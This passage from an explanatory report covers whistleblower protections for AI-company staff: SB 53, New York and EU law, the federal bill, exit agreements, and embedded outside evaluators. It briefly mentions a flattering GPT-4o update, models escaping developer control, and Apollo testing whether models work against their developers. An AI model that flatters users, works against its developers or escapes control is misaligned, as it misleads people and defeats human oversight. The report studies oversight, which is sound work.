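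A fairer test would compare similar teams in the same company, some of which lost a safety-minded member for reasons unrelated to work, such as a partner's new job in another city. If those teams later ran fewer tests or overruled more objections than the others, the departure would probably be the cause. Nobody appears to have done this for AI teams.

### Exits that nobody hears about

Most people who leave a job don't publicly explain why. Some stay silent because they want another job in the industry or have signed an agreement not to speak. Others threaten to resign but stay because their manager fixes the problem.

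Suppose 100 engineers privately tell their managers that they will leave over a safety problem. In 30 cases the company fixes the problem and the engineer stays. Another 60 engineers leave quietly, and nothing changes. The last ten leave publicly, and the company changes something in three of those cases. In this invented example, private threats worked 30% of the time, as did public exits after a private threat had failed. But newspaper readers would learn about the three successful public exits and not the 30 successful private threats.

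The bias can also work the other way. The ten who went public had the problems that managers were least willing to fix, so three successes out of ten may be more impressive than 30 out of 100. Without data on the hidden cases, it's impossible to tell which bias is larger.

An engineer who is thinking of resigning can fill in part of this record for her own company by asking a few people who left quietly in the last couple of years what they had asked for, what their manager said and whether anyone took over their work. Former colleagues are usually easy to find, and they can tell her more about her own manager than she could learn from Coxon's posts.

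## Legal protection, contracts and outside channels for employees

When an engineer objects to something her company is doing, her legal protection against retaliation depends on where she works, what her job is, whom she tells and whether the company has broken a law. The last condition causes the most trouble, because a company can build a dangerous AI model without breaking any law.

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains the software a large AI developer uses to train its models. She sees test results suggesting that the next model could give expert help to an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. The safety team has seen the same results and thinks the safeguards are good enough. She disagrees, but as far as she knows, the company has broken no laws.

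### Telling a manager

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason that the law doesn't forbid, so the training engineer needs a law that covers her. For decades, California has had a general whistleblower law that protects any employee in the state who tells a manager or a government agency about something she has reasonable cause to believe is illegal. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this law doesn't protect someone who reports only a danger and not a violation of the law. It also doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models.

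SB 53, California's law on the most powerful models, partly fills this gap. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It forbids them to punish a "covered employee" for warning a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger involves nothing illegal (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

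However, a covered employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Most ordinary engineers probably don't fit that description. LawAI says courts may have to decide how broadly to read it. It could cover anyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model's files can be a critical safety incident, or only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks.

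The training engineer can look for a clue to which reading is right before she risks her job. Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing every year. If her company writes to people individually and she has never received anything, it probably doesn't consider her covered.

For a danger to qualify under the law, a single incident must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, such as a biological weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI notes that a chatbot that endangered hundreds of people in separate conversations probably wouldn't qualify, because no single incident would be large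 enough.

SB 53 doesn't apply to the insurance engineer's company, which has never trained a model on that scale. If she works in California, she has only the general law, which would protect her if she reasonably believed that misstating customers' cover broke insurance or consumer law. She should therefore state that belief in her report instead of only describing the answers as harmful.

### Finding a broken promise

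The training engineer may be able to do something similar. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that violates its framework breaks the law and can face a penalty of up to $1 million. Any employee, including one with no safety duties, can report that violation under the general law.

She has a protected complaint if the company skipped a pre-release test that the framework promises, made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or failed to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Before she writes to her manager, it would be worth spending an evening comparing the framework with what she has seen.

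This protection depends on what the company has promised. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Employees also have little to report if the framework is vague.

### Using the company's hotline

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report catastrophic risks anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its response, and must share reports and responses with its directors at least once a quarter. An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but she needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation, so she may not be protected if her report turns out to be poorly founded and someone works out who sent it.

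Company policies can cover more people and more kinds of concern. The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) issued in January applies to contractors as well as employees. The company invites them to report any AI safety concern, including misleading outputs and gaps in the launch process. Staff can report anonymously through a hotline that OpenAI introduced in April 2024.

The policy handles safety concerns differently from misconduct. Someone who reports misconduct should get a reply within two working days, an update within 30 days and, in some cases, a later check for retaliation. Instead of formally investigating a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If it thinks they didn't, it can pass the matter to senior leaders or a board committee.

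That process might have helped the testers who disliked the flattering GPT-4o update, if their discussion never reached the people who approved the launch. It will probably help less for an engineer like this one, who thinks well-informed people made the wrong decision. Compliance could reasonably confirm that the decision-makers had all the facts and close the matter.

OpenAI's policy prohibits retaliation, which it defines to include isolating someone or reducing her responsibilities. But an American court might not treat such a policy as a contract, so an employee could find it hard to enforce. In an undated review, AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive that a frontier AI company had made public. Anthropic had published a policy about breaches of its own safety framework, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none.

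### Telling a regulator

A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general or to a federal authority. Other employees can report a suspected violation to a government agency. An employee who isn't covered and has found a danger but no violation is again protected mainly by company policy. OpenAI says its staff may report concerns to outside authorities without telling the company first.

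If the company retaliates, SB 53 gives a covered employee much the same help in court as the general law gives someone who reports a violation. If she was dismissed, for example, she must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Outsiders have been unable to determine whether OpenAI's October dismissals were for legitimate reasons. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues and, in deciding, must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to report.

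The fine is a much weaker deterrent. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A company probably has more to fear from damages, legal fees and having to explain its conduct in court.

A report may change nothing even if the law fully protects the employee who makes it. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and the state's emergency services office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a developer change a model. The attorney general can, however, pass an employee's report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

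### New York, Europe and Congress

The training engineer would be better off in New York. A broader version of the state's general whistleblower law took effect in January 2022. It protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. It also covers former employees and many contractors, and harm to one person can be enough. She would normally have to try to tell her employer before going to the authorities.

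New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but has no whistleblower clause like California's. It will still help employees indirectly, because they will be able to report violations of it under the general whistleblower law.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants, shareholders and volunteers as well as employees. Remedies vary by country. Like California's general whistleblower law, the directive mainly covers breaches of the law, but ignoring a danger may itself be a breach because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European AI Office also has an online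 tool for anonymous reports. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but she couldn't count on a European court to reinstate her if her employer fired her for reporting.

Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It was still a bill in July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues analysed it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and there is no sign that it has passed since. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

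The bill would protect ordinary engineers and contractors across the country who report a substantial and specific danger. However, Gitau and colleagues warn that its wording seems to protect them only if the company also failed to "appropriately respond". The training engineer's employer would say that its safety team had reviewed the results and responded. The bill also doesn't cover visas and leaves it unclear whether a dismissed engineer could recover shares she hadn't yet received, although visas and shares are two of the main reasons engineers keep quiet.

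| Law | In force | Who can report | Danger without a broken law? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | For decades | Employees | No | Damages, legal fees, court orders, fines up to $10,000, and a heavier burden of proof on the company |
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Yes, if catastrophic | Much the same as under the general law |
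| New York's general law | Current form since 2022 | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Yes | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| EU directive, for the AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Almost anyone with a work connection | Mostly no | Vary by country |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not law | Employees, former employees, contractors | Yes, with conditions | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

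### Acting with colleagues

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It excludes contractors and supervisors. Someone whose employer breaks this law has six months to complain to the National Labor Relations Board, which can order the company to reinstate her with back pay but can't fine it.

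Complaints about a product have weaker legal protection. During a dispute with their station, some television technicians in North Carolina handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention the dispute. The station dismissed them, and in 1953 the Supreme Court sided with the station.

If the engineers petition only about the insurance assistant's bad answers in Spanish, their petition might look much like those leaflets. They would be safer asking together for something that affects their own work, such as enough time to test or a promise that nobody will be punished for reporting errors.

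### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Contracts can restrict what people say even where no law does. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal a company's secrets, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even if the criticism relies only on public facts.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement that never expired and that they couldn't disclose. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Within days, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back anyone's equity. It also released former staff from the agreements, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

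On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reported it the same day. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to make four commitments, and some of what they wanted has since become law.

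| What the letter asked for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks | OpenAI dropped most of its own. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts | SB 53 requires an anonymous internal route for covered employees, with reports to directors |
| Freedom to criticise in public while protecting trade secrets | Up to each company |
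| No retaliation for revealing confidential information after other routes fail | No such rule in SB 53 or the federal bill. EU law protects it in limited cases |

*How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes SB 53's protections as a response to concerns that staff at AI companies had raised.

If the training engineer gives the test results to a journalist, SB 53 won't protect her. OpenAI classes leaks to the media as misconduct. In the EU, she might be protected if the authorities have failed to act on her report in time, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if going to the authorities would probably expose her to retaliation. If she gives only her opinion, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic, she avoids most confidentiality problems, but if she still works at the company, it may be able to dismiss her for that too.

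### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator may understand the test results better than a journalist or regulator would. In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), but an employee can't sue over a moral commitment.

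Anthropic has so far gone further than OpenAI. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, was getting access much like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

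Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees. It is less clear whether an engineer could give them a confidential document on her own initiative after her manager told her to drop the subject. She should get an answer in writing before she tries.

OpenAI's programme, which it announced on 16 November, is narrower. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Its terms suggest what would happen if the training engineer worked at OpenAI and contacted them:

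1. If she isn't on a list of approved employees, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).
2. Apollo can't publish what she says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes.
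3. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Requiring confirmation is sensible because one employee may be wrong or may reveal something that helps attackers. But because OpenAI must be involved, Apollo is a poor choice for anyone who wants to keep her concern from the company. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

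Another of the four, the nonprofit Transluce, has a six-week pilot starting in December. Transluce isn't taking payment, and OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. If the training engineer's worry concerned one of them, Transluce couldn't report it to the public but could report it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full findings.

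The companies and their evaluators are still arguing about access. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December, Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

Evaluators also have little legal protection. SB 53 doesn't protect them from retaliation, and Gitau and colleagues think the federal bill would leave out many of them because they don't work for the AI company. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement.

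### Whether anyone uses these protections

There are no public figures on how many people have used SB 53's protections in their first eleven months. From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly, anonymised report on what covered employees have disclosed. The report won't have to include disclosures that ordinary engineers make under the general law. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because companies might be behaving well, or staff might be afraid to report or unaware of the law.

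Some people have used older laws. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from approaching regulators. Google staff who lost their jobs over the Project Nimbus protests complained to the National Labor Relations Board. These cases show that technology workers know about such channels, but they don't show that the channels protected them.

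METR, an outside evaluator, has published findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, and NPR reports that they led to calls for regulation. This is evidence that outsiders can get information out of a company, but not that an employee's warning reached METR.

According to Gitau and colleagues, officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate accounting, many because the person worked for a subsidiary and not for the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. Engineers in California could have a similar problem if courts read "covered employee" narrowly, and the first engineer to discover this will probably have already lost her job.
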